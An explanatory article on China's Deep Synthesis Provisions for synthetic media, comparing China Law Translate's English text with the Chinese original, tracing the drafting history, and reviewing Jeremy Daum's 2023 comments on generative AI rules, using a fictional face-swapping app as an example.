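# China Law Translate on China's Deep Synthesis Provisions: the English Text of the Synthetic Media Rules and Jeremy Daum's Reading of Them

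## China Law Translate and the draft rules of 2022

The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions) are China's rules on synthetic media. They have been in force since 10 January 2023 and apply to online services that use generative algorithms to create or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Companies that run such services must check their users' identities, review inputs and outputs, and label much of the output as machine-made. "Deep synthesis" is the rules' term for the technology, which includes deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings of people), chatbots, music generators and photo retouching.

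The binding text is in Chinese. The English text that researchers and policy databases use comes from China Law Translate, a website of open translations and commentary on Chinese law.

### The site and its founder

Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, started China Law Translate in 2013 and is still a contributing editor, according to The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025). He lived in China for many years before returning to the United States. His ChinaFile biography gives criminal procedure as his main research field. He is also an authority on China's "social credit system" and, according to the podcast Sinica, is known as a debunker on the subject. He had therefore spent years disputing foreign accounts of Chinese public law before he turned to the AI rules.

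In April 2015 Daum explained how the site worked to the blog China Law & Policy, which itself contributed translations. The software split each document into single sentences, and any reader could open an editing panel and change one. Later visitors saw the new version, and the editors could use a log of changes to undo vandalism. Draft laws were among the busiest pages, since few others translated them. Asked how he guaranteed accuracy, Daum answered, "Oh, hah, I don't", and added that at least every reader could correct mistakes. However, only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the panel, so correction by readers was a weaker safeguard than the design suggests. The interview took place seven years before the deep synthesis rules, and the site's methods may have changed since.

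No translation on the site has legal force. According to the Law Library of Congress' *Translation of National Legislation into English* (2012), even an official English version of a State Council regulation gives way to the Chinese where the two conflict. The same survey helps explain why people use unofficial versions anyway. In 2012 the national legislature's English database had not been updated since 2008, the newest entry in the Supreme People's Court's collection dated from 2005, and many of the free unofficial collections were five or more years behind. Commercial services were current, but Daum complained in 2015 that they put documents behind a paywall and favoured business law.

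The site's English translation of the Deep Synthesis Provisions has become close to a standard text. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces it in full. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, had translated the draft itself but directs readers to Daum's site for the final rules. An error in the site's translation will therefore reach many readers, and the labelling article contains at least one, discussed below.

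### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011 to manage online content, with close ties to the Communist Party's propaganda system. Since 2018 at the latest, the CAC has formally been under the Party's Central Committee. The same institution has a Party name and a state name, and it makes rules and imposes fines under the state name.

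The Deep Synthesis Provisions are a departmental rule, the kind issued by agencies of China's State Council. Such rules are binding but rank below statutes, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. The Provisions cite three statutes as their basis (on cybersecurity, data security and personal information), and a law or administrative regulation prevails where it provides otherwise. China had no general AI statute when the Provisions took effect, and Arnold & Porter's *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023) describes regulators proceeding without one.

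In August 2022, DigiChina asked whether the CAC's provisions were departmental rules, since the agency is formally a Party body, and pointed to statutory wording that seems to treat them as something separate. The legal database China Justice Observer classes the Deep Synthesis Provisions as a departmental rule without comment. The CAC issued the final version with two ordinary ministries, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which probably makes that classification easier to defend than if the CAC had issued it alone.

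### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote the fullest English account of where the rules came from. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) starts from the finished text and traces its terms back through state media, official documents and industry reports.

The events that led to the draft rules began in February 2019, when an internet user calling himself "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. The video went viral, and its maker took it down and apologised within two days. By April a legislative subcommittee had announced an amendment to the civil code against fabricating a person's likeness. Around the same time the CAC asked an industry alliance to form a technical committee on AI and online content, which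 later gathered examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch.

The first labelling duty followed in November, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), provisions on online audio and video services that took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 11 requires both services and users to label "non-authentic" audio or video made with deep learning or virtual reality. Under Article 12, a service that finds such material without a label must stop transmitting it until it is labelled. A CAC official named deepfakes as a reason for the rules in a published Q&A (2019). Sheehan thinks the rules were likely a hurried response to Zao, and faults them for leaving both their scope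 and the labelling duty vague.

A second precursor concerned the algorithms that select and rank content. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the English text of these rules, in force since 1 March 2022. Most of their articles deal with news feeds, pricing and the treatment of delivery workers, but Article 9 requires a service that finds unlabeled algorithm-generated material to label it before it can spread further. DigiChina's editors thank Daum for noticing that the rules' ban on synthetic fake news parallels Article 11 of the 2019 provisions.

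Neither text uses the term "deep synthesis". When the Party's Central Committee called for regulation in December 2020, it spoke of deepfakes. "Deep synthesis" came from industry. In May 2020 the research arm of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, argued in a report that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral name. According to Sheehan, the phrase had never appeared in Chinese state media before that report. Twenty months later the CAC used it in the title of its draft.

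How the term got into the rules is less certain. Sheehan's earlier paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), credited Tencent with having "managed to introduce and popularize" it. The 2024 paper is more cautious and allows that regulators may have adopted the term through direct lobbying or picked it up as it spread gradually through policy circles. Sheehan also suggests that promoting the term may have partly backfired. Officials had been worried mainly about face swaps, and Tencent's report, which was meant to show off the technology's uses, showed them a much wider range of products. The rules ended up covering text generation and image enhancement as well. It is unclear from the public record whether the report caused this or the CAC had always intended the rules to be broad.

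Sheehan has only partial evidence about the drafting, since most of it happened in private. The CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have led it; one can sometimes infer the lead bureau from who collects comments on a draft. Such a draft usually goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and then to the ministries again. Regulators may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single rule, and some of those experts write parts of it.

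### The draft of 28 January 2022

The CAC published the draft under its own name on 28 January 2022, with an explanatory note citing impersonation fraud and defamation among the abuses it wanted to stop. DigiChina published an English version, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), one week later. Rogier Creemers translated it, and Graham Webster edited it "with reference to an alternative translation by China Law Translate", so Daum's site already had the draft in English by 4 February.

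The CAC took most of the year to finalise the text, adopting it on 3 November. The three issuing bodies signed it on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reports in *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023) that the text did not appear on the CAC's website until 11 December. The draft and final text both have 25 articles and share most of their content, but the labelling article changed in an important way.

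Article 14 of the draft would have required providers of five kinds of service to label their output prominently: text generation that simulates a natural person, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or altered faces and bodies, immersive virtual scenes, and any other service that generates content or significantly changes it. The fifth item is a catch-all, so the duty would have covered nearly everything a generative tool produces, even when its origin was obvious.

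Article 17 of the final text keeps the five items and adds a condition. In China Law Translate's English, which AGORA reproduces, the duty applies to services "which might cause confusion or mislead the public". The draft lacks this condition in both DigiChina's English and the Chinese original printed beneath it. The official Chinese text of the final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), includes it as 可能导致公众混淆或者误认的. The rules themselves therefore changed between January and November, and the translators did not introduce the difference.

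The condition makes the visible label depend on a judgement about the audience. A cloned voice reading the news plainly needs a label, while an obviously fantastical cartoon arguably does not. Neither the article nor the definitions at the end of the rules specify how likely the confusion must be or who decides. The site's English attaches the condition to the services, but the Chinese clause can also describe the situation in which a provider offers them. On that reading, the need for a label could vary from one use to the next. The draft had also specified where some labels should go, such as a spoken notice in audio or a line in the source note of a text, but the final article requires only a "reasonable position or location".

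The translation error is in the same article. The draft's third item referred to images and video of "virtual persons" (虚拟人物). The final Chinese drops "virtual", but the site's English version of the final rules, at least in AGORA's copy, keeps it. Most likely the translator revised the earlier translation and missed the deletion. The examples that follow include face swapping, which limits the confusion, but someone relying on the English alone could think the item covers only invented characters and not real people.

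Article 15 of the draft, which required providers to halt any content that lacked a required label until they had added it, was dropped from the final rules. This leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because Article 9 of the algorithmic recommendation provisions already required a label before further dissemination, and those provisions cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms.

The two texts also differ on who bears the duties. The draft defined a provider as any organisation that offered a deep synthesis service or supplied technical support to one, so a company that merely licensed its model to an app would have had all the same duties as the app, including labelling. The final text separates technical supporters from providers and gives them fewer obligations, mainly on training data, security assessments and registration with the regulator. Only the provider must apply the visible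 label. The final definitions are broader in that they include individuals, whereas the draft counted only organisations as providers.

The penalties also changed. Under Article 22 of the draft, a provider that broke the labelling article faced a warning and suspension of the business concerned until it corrected the violation, unless a higher law set a penalty. If the provider refused or the case was serious, the authorities were also to fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The final Article 22 sets no fine and refers violations to "relevant laws and administrative regulations", so an official who wants to fine a service for a missing label must find the penalty in another law. The CAC had kept the same range of fines in the final algorithmic recommendation provisions a year earlier, where it applies to the labelling duty in Article 9.

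## What the final rules require, in China Law Translate's English

Like AGORA and DigiChina, academic papers rely on China Law Translate's version of the final rules, though they credit it in different ways. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) lists the CAC as author and the site as publisher. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives the author as "Chinese Government", and only the web address shows that the English comes from someone else. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) links to both the translation and the Chinese original, but it summarizes the rules as requiring "conspicuous labels on synthetically generated content" and omits the condition about public confusion, which the translation includes.

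Software can now pass on the wording too. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built a question-answering system on AGORA's 947 documents. It finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers did not look for translation errors, but such a system cannot detect them because it does not have the Chinese text.

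The quotations below come from AGORA's copy, which carries a notice that it is unofficial and may omit translators' notes. AGORA also reformatted the text, so a phrase missing from its copy may still appear on China Law Translate's own page. Two other English versions are useful for comparison: Digital Policy Alert's *China: Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, and one in CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights law, titled *Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services* (2022). Digital Policy Alert's version shares two clear errors with China Law Translate's, in Articles 10 and 19. One translator may have consulted the other's work, so agreement between these two versions is weak evidence that a translation is correct.

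Swapreel, a fictional app run by a company in Hangzhou, shows how the duties fit together. It puts a user's face on an actor in a film clip. Users upload a photograph, choose a clip and can post the result to a public feed inside the app. The company licenses the face-swapping model from another firm.

### Scope and definitions

The purposes listed in Article 1 include national security, the public interest and "Core Socialist Values". Article 2 applies the rules to the use of deep synthesis to provide "internet information services". Rahmat Lim & Partners says this term comes from an older regulation and means providing information to users over the internet. By that definition, Swapreel is clearly covered, but a film studio that swaps faces with its own software and offers the tool to nobody else would probably fall outside the rules.

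AGORA's copy of Article 2 omits the territorial limit. The Chinese sentence opens with 在中华人民共和国境内, which Digital Policy Alert translates as "within the territory of the People's Republic of China". China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) likewise describes the rules as applying within China. The omission could seriously mislead readers of the English, who might conclude that China claims authority over deepfake services everywhere. Even the full sentence doesn't settle whether the rules cover a foreign app with users in China, since the phrase could refer to where a company runs the technology or to where it offers the service.

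In the site's English, Article 23 defines deep synthesis as technology that uses "generative sequencing algorithms". The Chinese term, 生成合成类算法, means generative and synthetic algorithms, and CYRILLA and Digital Policy Alert both translate it that way. "Sequencing" is a mistranslation that could suggest the rules cover only models that produce their output piece by piece, as many chatbots do, or even algorithms that rank search results. It also hides a link to the algorithmic recommendation provisions, which use the same Chinese term for one of the kinds of algorithm they regulate.

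The examples that follow limit the damage. Article 23 names six groups of technology and makes clear that the list is not exhaustive:

1. text, such as chapter generation, style conversion and question answering;
2. speech, such as text-to-speech and voice conversion;
3. other sound, such as music;
4. biometric features in images and video, such as generated or swapped faces;
5. non-biometric features in images and video, including image enhancement and restoration;
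6. digital characters and virtual scenes.

Swapreel belongs to the fourth group. An app that only repairs old photographs belongs to the fifth, so the rules cover it even if it doesn't generate new content. The company that offers Swapreel is the provider, and the firm that licenses the model is a technical supporter. "Users" include people who make a video and never post it.

Article 3 makes the CAC responsible for coordination, while the telecommunications and police authorities supervise within their own fields. Local offices divide the work in the same way. Article 4 requires services to keep to "the correct political direction", and Article 5 encourages industry bodies to write standards. Article 24 requires providers and technical supporters in online publishing, cultural activities or audiovisual programming to also follow the rules of the regulators for those fields. This could matter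 for Swapreel's video feed. Article 25 sets the starting date.

### Registering users and checking content

Article 7 requires Swapreel to have internal procedures, including ones for user registration, ethics review, data security, fraud prevention and emergency response. Under Article 8, the company must also publish its platform rules and alert users and the model supplier to their own security obligations.

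A new user then has to prove who they are. Under Article 9, they can use a mobile phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. Organisations can give their "uniform social credit code", an identification number, not a score. The article requires providers to verify users in general, but it explicitly bans them only from providing "information publication services" to anyone unverified. If Swapreel let an unverified visitor make a clip and save it privately, it would not break the ban, but it would arguably still break the general duty.

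Once the user has uploaded a photograph and chosen a clip, Article 10 requires the company to review both the input and the result, using software or human reviewers. The company must keep logs and maintain what the translation calls a "pool of characteristics" for recognising illegal and "negative" material. If it finds such material, it must deal with the material, keep a record and report it. It must also act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

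In the site's English, the report goes to "the telecommunications department or relevant departments in charge". The Chinese term is 网信部门, the cyberspace authorities, meaning the CAC and its local offices. China Law Translate translates the same term as "internet information departments" in Article 11, so this looks like a slip. A company that followed it would still report to the wrong regulator, and Digital Policy Alert has the same mistake. "Negative" is more a matter of style. Digital Policy Alert uses "harmful", as DigiChina did in its translation of the draft. That is probably the better word, since "negative" could make the article sound like a rule against criticism. However, the rules do not define the category, so Swapreel cannot work out from either word what to remove.

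Article 6 sets the basic prohibitions, mostly by reference to other laws. Nobody may use deep synthesis to produce or spread information that those laws prohibit, or to do other things they prohibit, such as endangering national security, harming "the image of the nation" or violating other people's rights. Providers and users also must not make or spread "fake news information". A Swapreel user who put a newsreader's face over their own and announced an invented flood would probably break this rule, and the article has no exception for satire.

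Its last sentence concerns the reprinting of news made with deep synthesis. China Law Translate's English, "The news information published by the source unit" of online news "shall be reproduced according to law", is hard to follow and reads like a duty to reproduce something. The Chinese requires people who republish such news to use the version from an outlet that counts as a source for online news. Digital Policy Alert's wording, which allows only news "from press units", makes this restriction clear. China Law Translate's version could mislead anyone running a news site, although it would make little difference to Swapreel.

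The false flood report would also trigger Article 11. When a provider discovers that someone has used its service to spread false information, it must "dispel the rumors", keep records and report to the CAC and other relevant authorities. Deleting the video might not be enough, because dispelling a rumour seems to require a correction, though the article does not describe one. Article 12 requires a channel for appeals and complaints, with published time limits for a response. A user whose account Swapreel had closed could use it, as could a stranger who found their own face in a clip.

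### Training data and consent

Article 14 requires both Swapreel and its model supplier to keep training data secure and to follow the personal information rules where the data contains personal information. Article 23 defines training data as "annotated or benchmark datasets" used to train machine learning models, and the Chinese text has the same limit. Read literally, this definition would leave out much of the data used to train a large generative model, since most of that data is unannotated text or images.

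The second half of Article 14 covers tools for editing faces and voices. If a Swapreel user uploads a colleague's photograph, the app must prompt the user to notify the colleague and obtain their consent. The article does not require the app to check whether the user has done so. It is also unclear whose consent a face swap requires, because the duty concerns the person "whose personal information is being edited", which could mean the colleague, the actor whose face is replaced, or both.

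China Law Translate translates the required consent, 单独同意, as "independent", but the usual translation is "separate consent". Digital Policy Alert uses "separate consent", and so does the journal China Law & Practice in its heading for the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis in Connection with Internet Information* (2022). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "separate individual consent" in its translation of China's facial recognition rules. In Chinese data protection law, 单独同意 means agreement to one particular use of the data, given apart from any general terms of service. "Independent" suggests that nobody put pressure on the person. The difference changes the duty, because accepting Swapreel's general terms, however freely, would not count as the colleague's separate consent to this video.

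### Labels on the finished video

Swapreel's video needs two kinds of label. Article 16 applies to all content that people generate or edit with a service. In the site's English, providers must "attach symbols" that do not interfere with use, and must store logs. Article 17 requires a "conspicuous label" on certain output. Article 18 forbids anyone from using technical means to remove, change or hide the "deep synthesis labels" that Articles 16 and 17 require.

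The Chinese text uses one noun, 标识, in all three articles, and Digital Policy Alert translates it as "mark" throughout. Someone reading only China Law Translate's English could look for a label in Article 16 and find "symbols" instead. A careful reader can work out the connection from the article numbers in Article 18, so the inconsistency is a smaller problem than the missing territorial limit. But "symbols" also suggests an icon on the screen, while the Chinese does not specify a form. The Cyberspace Administration of China later used the same noun for both visible notices and marks hidden in a file. Under the draft, the mark was meant to let providers recognise and trace their content, but the final Article 16 gives no purpose.

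The visible label requirement is easier to apply to Swapreel, because Article 17 names face swapping and a realistic film clip could easily confuse people. The Chinese text leaves open whether Swapreel could decide clip by clip, labelling a realistic scene and leaving a cartoon unlabelled. Digital Policy Alert's wording would allow this, because it attaches the condition about confusion to "content that may be misleading or confusing".

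For services outside its five categories, Article 17 requires only that the provider offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Few services seem to fall outside them, since the fifth category covers anything that generates or "significantly" alters content. A tool that slightly brightens a photograph would be one. A service whose output could not confuse anyone might be another, but only if the condition about confusion helps define the five categories, and the text can be read either way on that point.

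Article 18 applies to everyone, including people who never signed up for the service. A stranger who downloads the Swapreel video and uses software to erase its watermark breaks the rule. It is less clear whether cropping the picture counts as using "technical measures."

### Security assessments, filing and app stores

Some of the company's duties start before it has any users. Article 15 requires providers and technical supporters to review their algorithms periodically. They must also carry out security assessments of tools that generate or edit either biometric information, such as faces and voices, or objects and scenes that might involve national security or the nation's image. The company can do the assessment itself or hire a professional body.

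China Law Translate describes these as tools with certain "functional models or frameworks", but the Chinese text refers to models, templates and other tools with certain functions. The mistake is small but matters to Swapreel, because its ready-made film clips are templates in the ordinary sense. "Frameworks" sounds like software for developers, so a company relying on that word might leave the clips out of its assessment.

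Article 20 requires a further security assessment before a provider launches a product or function with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization". Rahmat Lim & Partners explain that related regulations apply this description to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and similar services, and any other channel through which the public can express opinions or organise. Swapreel's public feed would meet this test, though a version that only saved clips to the user's phone might not.

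The same test decides which providers have to file under Article 19, where AGORA's copy has its most serious problems. The first is that it says providers must "perform formalities for filing" without identifying the procedure, so a company could not tell from it what to file, where or when. The Chinese text refers to the algorithmic recommendation provisions, as do Digital Policy Alert and CYRILLA. Article 24 of those provisions requires a service to submit its details, including a self-assessment of the algorithm, within ten working days of launch.

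The other problem changes who must file. In the Chinese, the second paragraph of Article 19 extends the filing duty to technical supporters and names only them, as does CYRILLA's translation. China Law Translate's English covers "Deep synthesis service providers and technical supporters", and Digital Policy Alert makes the same addition. The extra words effectively cancel the first paragraph, which limits the duty to providers with influence on public opinion. Under the English text, the provider of the version of Swapreel without a feed would appear to need to file, although the Chinese does not require it. The draft had imposed the duty on every provider, so on this point the English makes the final rules look like the draft.

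Filing (备案) is also more demanding than the English word suggests, since *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes it as a form of approval before a product reaches the market. Companies submit a security self-assessment and receive an official number if the filing succeeds. Failure can keep a service from launching. The public sees only basic information, such as the developer and the algorithm's stated purpose. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm. China Law Translate's "filing" is a better translation of 备案 than CYRILLA's "registration", because Pi and colleagues use "registration" for 登记, a lighter procedure that involves no prior approval of substance.

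A deadline ten days after launch fits poorly with approval before launch, but Article 13 may explain part of the difference. It requires app stores to review deep synthesis apps before listing them, check their security assessments and filings, and act against apps that break the relevant rules, for example by refusing to list them, issuing a warning or removing them. Swapreel could therefore be within its ten days and a store could still refuse to list it without a filing number. Once Swapreel has the number, Article 19 requires it to display the number with a link to the public record. The display must be prominent, a minor detail that AGORA's copy omits.

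### Inspections and penalties

Under Article 21, the authorities can inspect Swapreel and its model supplier, and both must provide technical help and data. If inspectors find a larger security risk, they can require the company to suspend updates, new registrations or other services until it fixes the problem. Article 22 leaves penalties to other laws and calls for heavier ones where the consequences are serious. The police deal with violations of public order, and crimes lead to prosecution.

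If Swapreel published the film clip without a visible label, Article 21 would let officials stop the app from accepting new users, but only if they judged that the app posed a security risk of that size. One unlabelled clip of a user in a film scene probably would not pose such a risk, but a large number of fake news broadcasts might.

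## How Daum read the rules in spring 2023

On 11 April 2023, three months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. The final version, the Generative AI Measures, has been in force since 15 August 2023. China Law Translate translated the draft into English, and Daum wrote an overview of it for the site. He then discussed it on Sinica with Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium. The China Project published the transcript as *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. The conversation must date from late April, since the host, Kaiser Kuo, had heard that morning of Harry Belafonte's death on 25 April.

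Much of the conversation therefore concerns the April draft rather than the rules already in force. The speakers move between the two because they regard them as closely related. Kuo, citing Daum's overview, called the Deep Synthesis Provisions the draft's "direct ancestor". The overview grouped the draft's concerns under five headings: censorship and content controls, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation, and privacy and data protection. Daum thought only censorship took a form peculiar to China and that other countries were also struggling with the other four concerns.

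### Deep synthesis and generative AI

Kuo asked Daum what separates deep synthesis from generative AI. Daum answered that their definitions differ very little, since both cover computer-generated content in any medium. He acknowledged that the earlier deep synthesis rules apply only to services provided through the internet, and that generative models may be a subset of deep synthesis. He was surprised that the CAC was updating its rules so soon.

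Daum read the rules more broadly than the press did. When they took effect in January, Fortune (2023) presented them as a law on deepfakes. Lawyers read them more as Daum did. Arnold & Porter wrote in April that the rules "govern generative AI". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide for businesses, still calls the definition broad and gives text and question-answering as examples.

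Schaefer agreed about the wording but emphasised the history more. She said regulators had used "deep synthesis" to mean deepfakes. They worried about fabricated videos of leaders, false news and revenge pornography, and hardly anyone was thinking about generative AI. But they regulated what the algorithm does rather than one use of it, so the rules also covered chatbots, in her view "clearly" including ChatGPT. She summarised the scope as AI editing of content essentially without human intervention. Her summary is looser than the text, because the definition in Article 23 doesn't mention human intervention. The rules cover a clip made with Swapreel, the fictional face-swapping app, even though the user makes several choices before it is finished.

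If the old rules already covered ChatGPT, it is not obvious why the CAC needed new ones. Schaefer's explanation was that the earlier rules had left out training data. This is slightly too strong, because Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires companies to keep training data secure and to respect personal information in it. But it doesn't require the data to be accurate or free of copyright problems, whereas the April draft did. Sheehan gives two further reasons in his 2023 paper: labels suited fake images better than chatbot text, and the older rules did not cover services that operate offline.

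The two sets of rules also differ in scope, which Daum did not mention. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, point out that the April draft covered services offered to "the public" in China, while the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply whoever the customers are. If Swapreel's company offered an online version only to film studios, the provisions would still apply, but it was unclear whether the draft would have, since it did not define "the public". The final text partly resolved this. In China Law Translate's English, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces, Article 2 covers services to the public and exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

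### Providers and their suppliers

The April draft also lacked the Deep Synthesis Provisions' separate category for technical supporters. According to Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*, the draft did not distinguish companies offering back-end technology from those building applications, and it held both responsible for the content.

The final Measures kept the single category. Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, regards this as a loss, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions had recognised that one company often makes a model and another turns it into a product. In Pi's example, a company that builds its service on OpenAI's model counts as a provider, so it must take steps against discrimination when designing the algorithm and choosing the training data. But OpenAI designed the algorithm and chose the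 data, and the company has no access to the data or the design decisions. OpenAI is an unlikely supplier, since Sun and Zeng mention reports that it had begun blocking users in mainland China, but the argument applies equally to a company that builds on a Chinese model.

Sun and Zeng expected app companies to respond by using contracts to shift the risk to model developers. They said a fair result would depend on each side's resources and on what each knew about the model. A small company such as Swapreel's would probably have little bargaining power against a large supplier.

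The CAC had removed the same problem from the deep synthesis rules between the draft and the final text, but it did not do so in 2023. Pi's objection does not refute Daum's point about the technology, but it limits how a company can use that point. Both sets of rules remain in force, and the same model supplier could be a technical supporter under one and a provider under the other.

### Training data in the April draft

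Daum's sharpest criticism applied only to the April draft. Article 7 would have made providers guarantee the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Schaefer thought this would rule out training a model on the open internet, and she asked who would decide what counted as accurate or objective. Daum said the law did not define these terms. His overview gave the example of a famous artist's old picture of a unicorn. The content is false because unicorns do not exist, but a faithful copy of the picture is accurate, and the draft gave no way to choose between these two senses.

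Daum found the copyright clause circular. It prohibited training data that infringed intellectual property rights, but nobody had yet settled whether training a model on a protected work counts as infringement. The answer might depend on whether the model's output competes with the original. Daum saw a similar problem with personal information. Chinese law permits some photographs of street scenes with strangers in the background, but he could not tell whether a company would need every stranger's consent to train a model on such a photograph.

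Schaefer predicted that companies would object and that the final text would show what they had objected to. Daum had also said that Chinese regulators can act quickly because they are willing to walk back some of their rules. Both were right about this draft. The Law Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) reports that the final Measures ask providers only to take effective measures to improve the quality and accuracy of training data. The CAC also removed the fine of up to 100,000 yuan and the clause requiring providers to collect users' real identities. The Law Library adds that the CAC dropped providers' responsibility for the legitimacy of their data sources, but this may overstate the change, since Pi finds that the final text still emphasises lawful sources.

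China Law Translate published a chart comparing the draft and final Interim Measures on generative AI, and a separate overview of the main changes. It links to both at the top of its translation, which is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures*. The wiki's own summary mistakenly lists real-name verification as a requirement of the final Measures, though Article 9 of the older Deep Synthesis Provisions does still require it.

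### Two kinds of label

Daum's remarks on labels apply directly to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, because the April draft had no labelling scheme of its own and its Article 16 referred providers to those provisions.

Kuo asked whether it was enough to label everything that AI produces. Daum replied that the rules require two kinds of label. A visible label tells the audience, who probably did not make the content themselves, that a machine produced it. A second label, which he called technical, may sit in the code behind an image or text. Most users would never see it, but it lets someone find out which tool made the content. The visible label corresponds to Article 17 and the technical one to Article 16.

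This explanation is clearer than "symbols", the word his site's translation uses in Article 16. He partly inferred the technical label's purpose from the final text, but the earlier draft mentions tracing, which suggests that he was right about what the CAC wanted. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* reports that the 2025 labelling rules made the division explicit.

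Schaefer doubted that labels would work for text. A chatbot can print a notice beside its answer, but a user who copies the answer into another program may not copy the notice with it. She expected officials to work out the details with companies case by case, and was not sure they would ever write the results down.

Zhang (2023) raised a similar doubt about pictures in *China's New AI Regulations*, an article based on China Law Translate's version of the April draft. Zhang wrote that Baidu's image generator already watermarked everything it made, but nothing stopped people from taking screenshots. This is a better argument against the technical label than against the visible one, because a screenshot normally loses the information stored in the original file but keeps the watermark unless someone crops it out. Zhang also wrote that similar rules did not bind AI-generated text. The draft's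 only examples were images and video, but it referred to Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which includes text that simulates a real person's writing or conversation.

Daum himself was unsure about liability. If Schaefer copied text from an AI tool and posted it without its label, and Daum then reposted it, would Daum be liable for removing a label he never knew was there? He expected the authorities to work out an answer gradually.

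The wording of Article 18 favours the person who reposts, because someone who passes on text that has already lost its label has not removed, changed or hidden anything. The person who copied the text is in a weaker position, although it would be a stretch to call copying and pasting one of the "technical measures" that the article prohibits. The article also does not say whether removing a label unknowingly counts. China's labelling rules have since become more specific about who is responsible, and according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* they now assign duties to end users as well as companies.

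Despite these gaps, Daum thought the requirement was worth having because it established that people should tell their audience when they use AI. He described it as only a first step against misinformation.

### Identity and records

Schaefer linked the technical label to a broader principle of Chinese internet regulation, that someone should be responsible for everything online. A person shows an identity card to get a phone number and uses the number to open an account. Connected cars carry a chip registered to the owner. Tracing content back to the AI tool that made it extends the same idea, but she expected it to be much harder than tracing a SIM card.

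Daum compared the system to surveillance cameras in public places. The cameras create a record that the authorities can go back to when someone reports a problem, but this does not mean that someone is always watching. Real-name rules work the same way. Users can usually choose any alias, which is all that other users see, but the service keeps a record linking it to a verified identity.

A Swapreel user who posts the invented flood report as "RiverFan88" would be anonymous to viewers, but the company could match the alias to a phone number if the report caused a panic. Both speakers linked this to a different idea of privacy in China. Privacy law in Europe and the United States is supposed to restrain the government along with everyone else, whereas in China, they said, the government keeps its own access and protects people's data from companies, hackers and other users. Schaefer called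 her version of the contrast a wild oversimplification, but argued that the Chinese approach gives officials a real incentive to enforce privacy rules against companies.

Daum's comparison fits Article 9, on identity, and the logs that Article 16 requires. It fits Article 10 less well, because the provider must review inputs and results whether or not anyone has complained. For a Swapreel user, this is more like a guard watching the screen than a recording that nobody opens until something goes wrong. Daum was speaking about Chinese technology regulation in general, and his comparison leaves out this review, which is the part of the Deep Synthesis Provisions that users would notice most.

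### Old rules for new technology

Kuo asked how far censorship explained the new rules. Daum accepted that it was part of the explanation, but he thought it more useful to see China as applying its existing data rules and other laws to each new technology. He thought Bill Clinton had been right to compare regulating the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall, though people now quote the remark to show how wrong Clinton was about Chinese censorship. The internet keeps changing shape, and officials keep adding nails in the form of separate rules for livestreaming, comment sections, instant messaging, e-commerce, algorithms and now AI.

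The Deep Synthesis Provisions support this account well. Article 6 mostly refers to prohibitions in other laws, the filing system comes from the algorithmic recommendation provisions, and the labelling duty dates back to 2019. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a contributor made much the same point, writing that neither China nor the United States had departed from how it previously regulated internet technology.

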